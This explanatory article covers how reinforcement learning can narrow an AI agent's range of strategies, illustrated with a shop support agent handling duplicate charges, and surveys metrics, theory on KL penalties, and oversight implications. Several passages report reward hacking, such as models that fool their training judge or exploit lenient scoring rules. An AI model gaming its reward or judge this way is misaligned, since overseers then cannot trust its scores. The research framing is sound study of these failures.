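# Loss of strategic variety in AI agents after reinforcement learning, and what it costs oversight

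## What a strategy is and how reinforcement learning trains an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools and reading the results. Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program or another model scores the agent's own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many tasks have several acceptable solutions, and researchers disagree about whether RL leaves an agent with only one of them. It is also unclear how such uniformity would affect oversight, in which people, models and programs check what an agent does.

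For example, a customer writes to a shop's support agent to say that her card shows two charges for one order. The agent can first ask her a question, such as whether she placed a second order by mistake. It can check the order and payment records and refund the extra charge without asking her anything. Or it can pass the case to a human colleague with a short summary. Suppose the shop's policy permits all three, and each of them, done well, gets the customer her money back.

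Real policies often give the agent less choice. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes 132 customer-service cases under a written policy. The agent must escalate in 34 of them and verify the customer's identity before acting in 10. In another 71 it must approve or refuse by rule, although in 68 of these the policy also lets it offer to pass a refused case to a manager. An agent that always escalates when the policy requires it has not lost any strategies, because that loss can only occur where the policy allows more than one.

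### The agent loop

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, including all its actions and observations. Papers usually call it a trajectory or a rollout. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an older form of RL for language models, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response, and the episode ends. An agent instead repeatedly receives an observation that shows only part of the situation, takes an action, and receives a new observation that depends on what the action did. The survey divides actions into text, which addresses a reader and doesn't change the outside world, and tool actions, which fetch information or change something. The support agent's question to the customer is text, while its look-up and refund are tool actions, the first fetching information and the second changing the shop's database.

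In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool. The model writes until it has completed a search query. The software then halts it, runs the search, pastes the retrieved passages into the model's context and lets it continue. A run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit of 10 turns or 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Customer support agents work in much the same way, but they talk with a customer as well as using tools.

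### Strategy, wording and variety

A strategy is how an agent approaches the task in a given run, such as asking first or acting at once, regardless of how it words its messages. Asking "Did you place one order or two?" and asking "Before I refund anything, could you confirm how many orders you made?" are the same strategy. Two agents can also end with the same polite message about a refund after using different strategies, for example if one checked the payment records and the other took the customer's word.

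Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, draw this distinction for mathematics. Two correct solutions differ in approach if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint on it, as when one uses coordinates and the other pure geometry. Differences in notation, layout or exposition are surface variation. Agents that operate a screen also show surface variation. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, point out that an agent made to choose its actions more randomly may only tap different points on the same button. They treat a strategy as a short description in words of what to do next to get closer to the goal.

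None of this determines how finely to divide strategies, and any count of strategies depends on that choice. Suppose one agent opens the payment record before the order record, and another opens them in the reverse order. For the purpose of handling a refund, they are probably following the same strategy, but an auditor who wants to know what each agent had seen when it decided might count two. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, let the user choose which features of a run matter, such as the kinds of action it contains or the places it visits.

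It also helps to distinguish choosing a strategy from executing it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a run as the product of two probabilities: that the model picks strategy z for task x, and that it then produces answer y using z. A support agent that asks first in half its runs can therefore improve in two ways. It can get better at reading customers' replies, which leaves its mix of strategies unchanged, or ask less often, which changes the mix.

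Strategic variety is the number of acceptable strategies an agent uses on the same task, together with how evenly it uses them. An agent that checks the records in 98 runs out of 100, asks first in one and hands over in one has three strategies but very little variety. The definition covers repeated runs of one task by one agent. An agent that always checks the records when the problem is a duplicate charge, and always asks first when it is a wrong address, has no variety on either task, even though it treats them differently. Variety between models is also separate. If two shops buy agents from different developers, and one agent always asks first while the other always checks the records, the market contains two strategies but each agent has only one.

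### Training by comparison within a group

Much current RL for language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO drops the second model and compares attempts at the same task with one another.

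The procedure needs a score for each run. In customer service, this score often depends only on the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline support, compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The conversation and look-ups can otherwise vary freely. Under this rule, asking first and checking the records can both get full marks, but a hand-off leaves the second charge in place and gets nothing unless the designers made it the correct outcome. The score can therefore rule out a strategy that the shop would accept and cause the agent to abandon hand-offs.

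Suppose, then, that the shop's scoring program gives 1 to a correct refund and 1 to a hand-off with the right facts, and 0 to everything else. The training software has the agent attempt the duplicate-charge case eight times:

| What happened in the run | Runs | Score | Score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first, then refunded the right charge | 2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Asked first, then misread the reply | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
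| Checked the records, then refunded the right charge | 3 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Checked the records, then refunded a different order | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Passed the case on with the right facts | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |

Six of the eight runs succeed, so the mean score is 0.75. The software subtracts the mean from each score, and the original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43. The result, called the run's advantage, is about +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure. The update raises the probability of the runs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

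When the score comes only at the end, every token the agent writes in a run receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes the decision to check the records more or less likely along with the greeting and the sign-off. Jayadas and colleagues exclude text returned by tools, because otherwise the model would learn to predict passages it had not written.

If all eight runs succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the comparison does not change the agent's preferences. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a version of GRPO that discards such groups and also skips the division by the standard deviation. In the mixed group above, no acceptable strategy earns a higher score than another for the same quality of work, but the unscaled advantages add up to −0.25 for the ask-first runs, 0 for the records-first runs and +0.25 for the hand-off. Two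 mistakes in eight attempts are enough to shift the agent's preferences slightly. The theory of narrowing deals with whether such shifts cancel out or build on one another over thousands of updates.

### The KL penalty, and learning by imitation

Many versions of the procedure add a KL penalty to the training objective, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL began. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A weight, written β, sets its strength. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, a large β penalizes drift strongly and a small one allows more aggressive pursuit of reward.

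In the support case, suppose the starting model chooses its strategies in the proportions shown in the table, asking first in three of eight runs, checking the records in four and handing over in one. If training makes it check the records every time, the divergence in its choice of strategy is ln 2, or about 0.69. At the weight of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the penalty is about 0.03, against a reward of 1 for a success. At the 0.001 of Jayadas and colleagues, it is less than a thousandth. If training instead made the model hand over every time, the penalty would be three times as large, because the starting model did so rarely. Real implementations estimate the divergence token by token, so these figures only indicate scale.

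The penalty keeps the agent close to a reference model. If that is the starting model, and it already checks the records in nearly every run, the penalty helps preserve that behavior. The iterative form of GRPO instead resets the reference to the current model at each round, so the penalty applies only to recent changes. Developers differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, retains it to stop the model from drifting too far, whereas *Olmo 3* removes it "as a common practice" to allow freer updates.

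Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example runs instead of scores. Developers collect the runs from people or from a stronger model, then train the model to make each action in them more probable given everything that came before it. If every example of a duplicate charge begins with a look-up, the model learns to begin with a look-up, and the examples don't show that asking the customer a question would have worked as well. Under RL, the model tries things itself, and any success counts, including one that no example contained. But RL can reinforce only what the model actually tries. Developers often apply SFT before RL, so an agent may have few strategies left when RL begins. Finding out what RL did therefore requires comparing the trained agent with the model as it was just before RL.

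### Three meanings of collapse

Narrowing is a fall in strategic variety during training. Papers use names for it such as diversity collapse, mode collapse and entropy collapse, the last of which refers to policy entropy, the unpredictability of the model's next token or action. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training that concentrates too much on solutions the model already found likely and neglects other correct ones. A narrowed support agent checks the records every time and refunds the right charge, so someone who looks at one run at a time will find nothing wrong with it.

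"Collapse" can also mean that training breaks down. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that lost the ability to issue well-formed tool calls. The markers that open a tool call and end a turn became increasingly probable, appeared in ordinary replies, and eventually made up almost all of the output. The paper concludes that the underlying skill survived, because the model still worked fairly well with a different format. An agent in this state has no acceptable strategy, and the failure is visible in its success rate.

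An agent can also learn a trick that earns reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports models that got high scores from the judge model used in training but lower scores from a stronger judge. The KL penalty did not prevent this at any weight tested. Rule-based scoring can also be exploited this way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would give full marks to an agent that processed a return without the customer's confirmation, which violates the shop's policy.

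Counting strategies does not distinguish a trick from narrowing, because behaviour becomes uniform in both. The difference is whether the remaining strategy is acceptable, which can depend on how often the agent uses it. For example, if the scoring program checks hand-offs carelessly, an agent may learn to hand off every duplicate charge. Each hand-off is within policy, but if the agent does nothing else, the shop is paying a lot just to have messages forwarded.

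### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether RL narrows the range of strategies agents use. Petrenko and colleagues argue that many common RL algorithms naturally reduce policy entropy during training, and with it the range of runs a model explores. Cheng and colleagues describe a broader disagreement over whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it more likely to use those it already has. Much of that debate relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and much of it concerns mathematics problems that a model solves in a single response. Agents may differ because their strategies can vary in more than reasoning. A support agent's strategies, for example, differ in their side effects and the tools they use, and RL for agents that talk to users, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), adds a second, unpredictable party to every run.

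The other dispute is over how narrowing affects oversight, assuming it happens. Fu and colleagues argue that an agent with several strategies is more likely to have a workable one left when a tool fails or an object is missing. The related worry for oversight is that a narrowed agent makes the same mistake in every case of the same kind, so an overseer learns very little from a second run that agrees with the first. By contrast, Yao and colleagues want agents that behave consistently across millions of conversations, and propose measuring the chance that all of k runs succeed. An overseer who knows that the agent always checks the records before a refund can treat any refund without that check as a warning sign.

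Neither paper is directly about oversight, and the two aims conflict less than they seem to. The measure Yao and colleagues propose requires the same result each time, which an agent could achieve with three different strategies. Uniformity helps overseers when they know the agent's one strategy well enough to notice a departure from it, but hurts them when that strategy has a fault they have not found.

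## How strategic variety is measured

Suppose a support agent sometimes started by asking the customer before RL, but starts every run by checking the records after RL. Whether a study reports this as a loss of variety depends on what it measures. Researchers have compared token probabilities, actions, successes, whole runs and labelled strategies, and these measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two sets of runs.

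### Entropy of tokens, actions and runs

Policy entropy is the cheapest measure, because the training software already computes the probabilities it needs. If the model picks its next token or action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), the entropy in that situation is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s),

summed over all options. Researchers average it over the situations the agent meets. It is 0 when the model is certain of its next token and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely.

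Policy entropy is averaged over every token, but few tokens decide the strategy. The choice between asking the customer and checking the records may depend on one token in a run of 200. If the agent chooses each option half the time, that token adds 1 bit to the total, or 0.005 bits to the average per token. The agent can therefore start always choosing the same option with almost no change in policy entropy. Entropy can also fall a long way just because the agent has settled on one greeting.

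*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) applies the same entropy formula to logs, using the share of each kind of action in the recorded runs. This action entropy can be computed without access to the model, but it counts the different steps of a fixed routine as variety. In a test on synthetic logs, an agent that always took the same two steps scored 1 bit, and a planning agent that always went through the same five steps scored 2.32 bits.

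Entropy over whole runs corrects this by treating each complete sequence of steps τ as one outcome:

H(runs) = −Σ p(τ) log₂ p(τ),

where p(τ) is the share of runs that follow the sequence. Both fixed routines score 0. The two formulas can also rank agents differently. Among the synthetic agents, one that planned before acting had a higher action entropy than one that could search and run code (2.80 against 2.25 bits), but a lower entropy over whole runs (1.80 against 1.89). Tool entropy uses the share of calls that go to each tool. An agent with only a search tool scores 0 on it, however differently it searches from run to run.

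Each synthetic agent attempted each of six tasks three times. Three runs of one task can give at most 1.58 bits of entropy, so the scores of 1.80 and 1.89 must include differences between tasks. Measuring strategic variety as defined here requires computing the entropy for each task separately and then averaging the results.

The result also depends on how the logs describe a step. Arigbabu ran a study-planning agent on two software frameworks and got identical entropies, because the same template had reduced both sets of logs to the same five steps. Arigbabu warns against concluding that the two systems behaved identically, and uses entropy to describe behavior rather than rate it, since low entropy can mean focus or rigidity and high entropy can mean exploration or failure to settle.

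### Success over repeated runs

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, needs only a record of successes and failures. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn from the n are all failures. At k = 1 the estimate is the ordinary success rate, and at large k it mostly shows whether the agent ever succeeds.

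Researchers often use pass@k as a stand-in for variety, with some justification. Lee and colleagues built sets of solutions to mathematics problems that were equal in size and average quality but covered different numbers of approaches. For all three models they tried, the sets with more approaches led to better results under repeated sampling. But a high pass@k doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has varied strategies, because an agent with one reliable strategy also has a high pass@k.

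In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) compare two models they trained differently. On text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, the models reached almost the same pass@128 (73.7% and 74.8%), but the first produced an average of 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question and the second 9.1.

For agents, the number of attempts is only one of two limits that matter. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director before it can search for the nationality, so a run with a single search will usually fail however often one repeats it. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run has at most T rounds of interaction. The estimate is

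pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n−c_T, k) / C(n, k),

where c_T is the number of successes among n runs with that limit. With T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k. One can then compare the gain from doubling k with the gain from allowing one more round.

In the support case, asking the customer a question takes a round because the agent has to wait for a reply. A tight limit T on rounds can therefore rule out asking first while still allowing an immediate hand-off. If success rises sharply with T, the agent relies on longer exchanges, but the success rates don't measure how many different long strategies it has.

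Zhai and colleagues use the measure to test whether RL lets search agents solve questions that the starting model cannot solve at all. They define an agent as able to solve a question if it would ever succeed in unlimited attempts, but in practice they draw 64 runs. An agent that solves a question in 1% of runs has a 53% chance of failing all 64, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the questions that appear newly solvable.

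### Counting and comparing runs

A more direct method is to count the different things the agent did. Zhai and colleagues took 64 runs per question, standardized the text of the search queries, and counted the distinct ordered lists of queries. They also computed a novelty fraction, the share of a trained model's lists that appeared in none of the starting model's runs on the same question.

The starting model produced about 40 distinct lists per question. Each question needs two linked searches, and there are surely not 40 strategies for that. Adding one word to a query makes a new list, so the count includes a lot of rewording. When most lists occur only once, a second batch of 64 runs from the same untrained model would also contain many lists missing from the first, so a trained model's novelty fraction is informative only when compared with the fraction for that second batch.

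Counts also treat any two different runs as equally different. Fu and colleagues instead summarize the features that the user has chosen in a descriptor φ of each run, and measure how far apart the descriptors are. For n runs, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 2 / (n(n−1)) × Σ d(φ(τᵢ), φ(τⱼ)),

summed over all pairs of runs, where d is a distance between two descriptors. A support agent's descriptor could record which tools it called and whether it asked a question before the refund. The wording of the question would then make no difference.

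In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Fu and colleagues trained an agent with an added reward for this distance. When the descriptor was the places the agent visited, the distance rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. When the descriptor was the kinds of action it took, training mainly changed the mix of actions. A reported gain in variety therefore applies only to the features someone chose to record, and the agent may not have changed in other ways.

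The mean distance can also obscure how the runs group together. Ten runs split between two distant rooms can have a higher mean distance than ten runs spread over ten neighboring rooms. The same paper tests an alternative based on the determinant of a matrix of similarities between runs. In its basic form, this measure is 0 if any two runs have the same descriptor, so it favors sets without duplicates.

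### Counting correct strategies

Moussa and colleagues built their measures around correct answers, whereas sequence counts and descriptor distances are calculated the same way whether or not a run succeeded. They label each SQL query by its parse tree, the structure a database derives from the query before executing it. A query that joins two tables gets a different label from one that filters through a nested query, but renaming a table doesn't change the label. Fixed rules assign the labels, so they don't depend on another model's judgment. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

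Their first measure, U@k, is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples. If c_s of the n samples are correct and use strategy s, then

U@k = Σ [1 − C(n−c_s, k) / C(n, k)],

summed over strategies. Each term is the pass@k of a single strategy. When all the correct samples use one strategy, U@k equals pass@k, and it exceeds pass@k when there are more.

The second, effective diversity, is the average difference between two samples, counting only pairs in which both are correct:

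ED = 2 / (n(n−1)) × Σ rᵢ rⱼ (1 − sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)),

summed over all pairs. Here r is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for an incorrect one, and sim is the similarity of the two parse trees, from 0 to 1.

Retention compares the trained model with the starting model by name of strategy. If S₀ is the set of correct strategies the starting model produced for a question and S is the trained model's set, retention is

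|S ∩ S₀| / |S₀|,

averaged over the questions for which the starting model had at least two correct strategies.

The measures differ because U@k and effective diversity also rise when a model becomes more reliable. More correct samples give the model more chances to find a strategy, which raises U@k, and produce more pairs that count toward effective diversity. On Spider, a set of questions about databases the model had not trained on, one trained model kept only 60% of the starting model's strategies but had a higher effective diversity, 31.4% against 27.9%.

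Retention counts a strategy as kept even if it falls from 60 samples in 128 to one. Chance also lowers the score. If a model uses a strategy once in 128 samples on average, a second batch of 128 has a 37% chance of missing it, so the starting model would score below 100% even without further training. The fair baseline for a trained model's score is therefore the score of a second batch from the starting model.

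Runs that use SQL are unusually easy to label. Rules can also sort a support agent's tool calls, which have a fixed format too, but deciding whether the agent's question to the customer was relevant to the refund requires understanding the text. Researchers need people or a model to read the runs for that.

### When rewording passes for a new strategy

Lee and colleagues tested how well automatic text measures agree with people's judgments of strategy. They used 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 mathematics problems. Seventeen annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach, with two independent judgments per pair. The two judgments matched for 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest.

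They compared these labels with two common measures. One counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share. The other uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both measures sometimes rated two versions of the same approach as less similar than two different approaches.

The study traces the errors to two causes. The first is that correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. The median overlap in individual words was 61.2%, and both measures did markedly worse on problems with more overlap than that. The second is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes were enough to make pairs with the same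 approach measure as further apart than pairs with different approaches.

To work at a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. It disagreed with them on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators were unanimous, but on 10 of the 16 where they were split, so it is dependable on clear cases and unreliable on borderline ones. The conclusions held when the researchers repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

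Tests with this judge showed that five existing measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. The measures can therefore detect an agent's collapse to a single strategy more easily than the loss of one strategy among several.

The researchers then trained two small models with RL and measured Cov@16, the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. Because the number of correct solutions is fixed, a rise in accuracy can't inflate the count, as it can with U@k. Standard GRPO lowered Cov@16 from 2.30 to 1.79 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Over the same training, the smaller model's pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, so someone tracking only pass@k would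 have missed the narrowing.

A variant of training that also rewarded differences in text ended lower still, at about 1.52 for both sizes. Its solutions became more varied in wording late in training, but 80.6% of that gain came from pairs that used the same approach. Directly rewarding variety in approach did not work either. When a second language model judged variety during training, its count of approaches fell by 18%, while the count by GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, fell by 38%. The trained model had learned to write solutions that only the judge used in training counted as different.

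These results come from mathematics problems that a model answers in one response. The coverage figures include only problems that every version of the smaller model solved at least 16 times, so they provide little evidence about harder problems. But the errors in the text measures are likely to be at least as large for support agents, because their runs contain the same greetings, policy statements and order details whatever the strategy.

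*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) is another attempt to improve on word overlap and embeddings. Its method gives a base model several responses in a row and measures how hard the last one still is to predict, in bits per byte. A second factor lowers the score of implausible text. The score fell at every stage of training of one open model, from the base version through imitation and preference training to RL. But in a test on artificial sets of responses, scrambled responses scored higher than coherent ones with one of the two base models (0.29 against 0.19), so a change in this score still doesn't establish a change in strategy.

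### Variation that ignores the task

All of these measures compare runs of the same task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a loss that appears only when one compares different tasks. Let Z be the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, and X everything in its context at that point. The total variation in reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

The conditional entropy H(Z|X) measures how much the reasoning Z varies when the input X stays the same. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, or equivalently, how well one could guess the input from the reasoning.

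The same split applies to strategies. Suppose duplicate charges and wrong addresses are equally common. One agent always checks the records when the problem is a duplicate charge and always asks first when it is a wrong address. Another chooses between the two strategies with equal probability in every case. Both agents have a total entropy of 1 bit, but the first agent's entropy is entirely dependence on the task, while the second's is entirely variation within the task.

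Wang and colleagues use the name "template collapse" for reasoning that still varies between runs on the same input but no longer depends on what the input is. The coin-tossing agent is an extreme case. Narrowing is a different failure, in which the agent may respond well to the differences between tasks but handles each one in a single way. Wang and colleagues call the equivalent state in reasoning "compressed". In a further state, the reasoning neither varies nor depends on the input, and the agent writes much the same thing for every task.

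Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the researchers estimate it from the training runs, without an extra model. They take a batch of P inputs with several pieces of reasoning for each, and calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece after its own input and after every other input in the batch. One version of the estimate is the share of pieces that are most probable after their own input. Under complete template collapse this falls to 1/P, which is 1.6% for 64 inputs. Another version takes the log-probability of a piece given its own input, subtracts its log-probability under an even mixture of all the inputs, and averages the difference per token.

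The experiments mainly used a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, navigation on a slippery grid, web shopping and search. In ordinary training, the estimated mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while the conditional entropy stayed high. Across training runs with different settings, the best mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

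Mutual information was the better guide, but its correlation of 0.39 is modest and accounts for only about 15% of the variance in rank. The entropy correlations are so close to zero that they mostly show entropy is uninformative, though the paper treats them as evidence that entropy points in the wrong direction.

The proposed cause is weak reward signals. When all the runs of a task score nearly the same, the reward barely affects the update, so the KL penalty and any entropy bonus dominate. These terms act in the same way on every task. Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the rewards varied between runs. They found that the reward's contribution to the update grew with this variation, while the contribution of the other terms stayed the same size. They argue that, over many updates, these other terms make the agent's responses to different tasks more alike.

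To test this, they trained four models on the box-pushing puzzle, each on a different quarter of the tasks:

| Variation in reward | Success | Mutual information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The model trained on the lowest quarter depended least on its input but had the second-highest entropy, so judged by entropy alone, it would have looked like one of the healthier runs. Training only on tasks with varied rewards raised both success and mutual information in most settings. But in one comparison, when the researchers kept every task and discarded the middling runs, success on the puzzle rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

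The study also measures only the text of the reasoning, not the actions that follow. An agent could write the same boilerplate before every refund and still choose the right tools for each case. Researchers would have to apply the formula to strategy labels to find out whether the agent's strategies depend on the task.

### Ten runs before training and ten after

The duplicate-charge task shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose the shop runs its agent ten times before RL and ten times after it, with these results:

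| Steps in order | Strategy | Runs before (successful) | Runs after (successful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked customer, opened order, refunded | Ask first | 4 (2) | 0 |
| Opened order, opened payment, refunded | Check records | 4 (3) | 4 (4) |
| Opened payment, opened order, refunded | Check records | 0 | 4 (4) |
| Opened payment, refunded | Check records | 0 | 2 (1) |
| Opened order, handed over | Hand over | 2 (1) | 0 |

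Six runs succeed before training and nine after. Three of the measures give:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@2 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Entropy over sequences of steps | 1.52 bits | 1.52 bits |
| U@5, correct strategies in five runs | 2.19 | 1.00 |

Pass@2 rises because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Entropy stays the same because both sets of runs are split four, four and two among three sequences, even though the sequences in the later set are all ways of checking the records. U@5 falls by more than half, and only this measure reflects the loss of asking first and handing over.

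That result depends on the labels. An auditor who cares about what the agent had read at each point might count the three ways of checking the records as separate strategies. With those finer labels, U@5 rises from 2.19 before training to 2.45 after it, so training appears to have added variety. Both calculations are correct, but the coarser labels are the right ones for someone who wants to know whether the agent still consults customers.

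A strategy can also be missing from a small sample by chance. If the trained agent still asked first in 40% of its runs, there would be a 0.6% chance of seeing no questions in ten runs. If it still handed over in 20% of them, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no hand-offs in ten runs. The shop can be fairly confident that the agent now asks less often, but not yet that it hands over less often.

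### What a sound comparison needs

The two models should have the same prompts, tools, limit on rounds and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its tokens. Zhai and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and Moussa and colleagues at 1.0, so their counts would not be comparable even if the tasks were the same. In customer service tasks, the simulated customer also has to stay the same, because the agent has no reason to ask how many orders she placed if she volunteers that she placed only one.

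Only successful runs should count towards strategic variety. An agent that fails in ten different ways has no acceptable strategy, and Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that responses can score as diverse on their measure even when they all fail. The best comparison draws the same number of successes from each model, as Lee and colleagues did, and reports the success rate separately. However, this excludes tasks that one of the models rarely solves, and a second strategy may have helped most on those tasks.

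The strategy labels must not depend on wording, and the researcher should define them before looking at the results. If rules can't assign the labels, a model can, provided that someone has checked it against human judgments and it played no part in the agent's training.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare a strategy the evaluator wants to detect. An evaluator needs 59 successful runs on a task to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that the agent uses in 5% of its successes there. Scoring a second batch from the starting model in the same way shows how much of the difference between the starting and trained models would have appeared without any training.

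## Why reinforcement learning might favour one strategy

Several theoretical papers argue that small shifts in an agent's preferences, like the one in the group of eight support runs, build up over many updates instead of canceling out. Some attribute this buildup to the training objective, in which case better data or more exploration would not prevent it.

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its actions. The papers answer two different questions: which policy scores best on the objective, and which policies the model passes through during training. A model can lose variety during training even if the best policy is as varied as the starting model.

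### The best policy under a KL penalty

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where R(y) is the score of run y, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a perfect optimizer would find. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

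J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), with π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each run and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

For any two runs Z cancels, which leaves

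π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β).

Suppose the starting model checks the records in 60% of its successful runs and asks first in the other 40%, and the shop takes 0.05 off the score of every run that includes a question, because customers are slow to reply. With β at 0.01, this penalty multiplies the odds in favor of checking the records by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1.5:1 to about 223:1. Asking first falls from 40% of successes to less than half a percent, although the designers wanted only slightly fewer questions. With β at 0.001, a value that developers use, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

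If the gap of 0.05 favoured asking first instead, the agent's preference would depend on the size of the penalty, β. The two strategies are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the starting odds, which is 0.05 / ln 1.5, or about 0.12. The agent still mostly checks the records if the penalty is heavier, and mostly asks if it is lighter. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem where the formula gives a switch at 0.132, and the preference reversed between 0.15 and 0.10.

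When two runs have the same score, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A lighter penalty therefore doesn't improve the odds of a strategy the starting model rarely used against an equally good one it used often. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure of the objective because they want every high-scoring run to have a high probability, and they propose a change to the rewards, MARA, that would achieve this. But an agent that starts and ends training with a 60:40 split between two strategies has not lost variety. Of the two effects they describe, only the exaggeration of small reward gaps reduces variety during training, while the other preserves any imbalance in the starting model.

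The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026), adds that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is true of the best policy under that objective, which depends only on the rewards, the reference model and the penalty, but algorithms can differ in how close they get to it.

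*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove an apparently opposite result, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every action some probability, so does π*, because an exponential is never zero. Both results are correct, but they use different definitions of collapse. This proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, so it counts a strategy with a probability of one in 10²¹ as available, even though no customer will ever encounter it.

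An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being unpredictable, has this problem too. It is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model assigns every action equal probability, so small reward gaps have the same exponential effect.

### When a difference in success rates matters

Customer service tasks are often scored 1 or 0, so one strategy usually beats another by succeeding more often. Suppose checking the records works 90% of the time and asking first works 85%. Whether this difference acts like a reward gap of 0.05 depends on why the runs fail.

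If asking fails because some customers misremember their orders, the agent can't prevent this. It is choosing between expected scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and with β at 0.01 the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring strategy by 148. But if asking fails because the agent sometimes misreads a clear reply, the best policy eliminates the misreadings and keeps the successful runs of both strategies. With a small β, each strategy's probability is then proportional to how often the starting model used it successfully, so the difference in success rates changes the odds only by a factor of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

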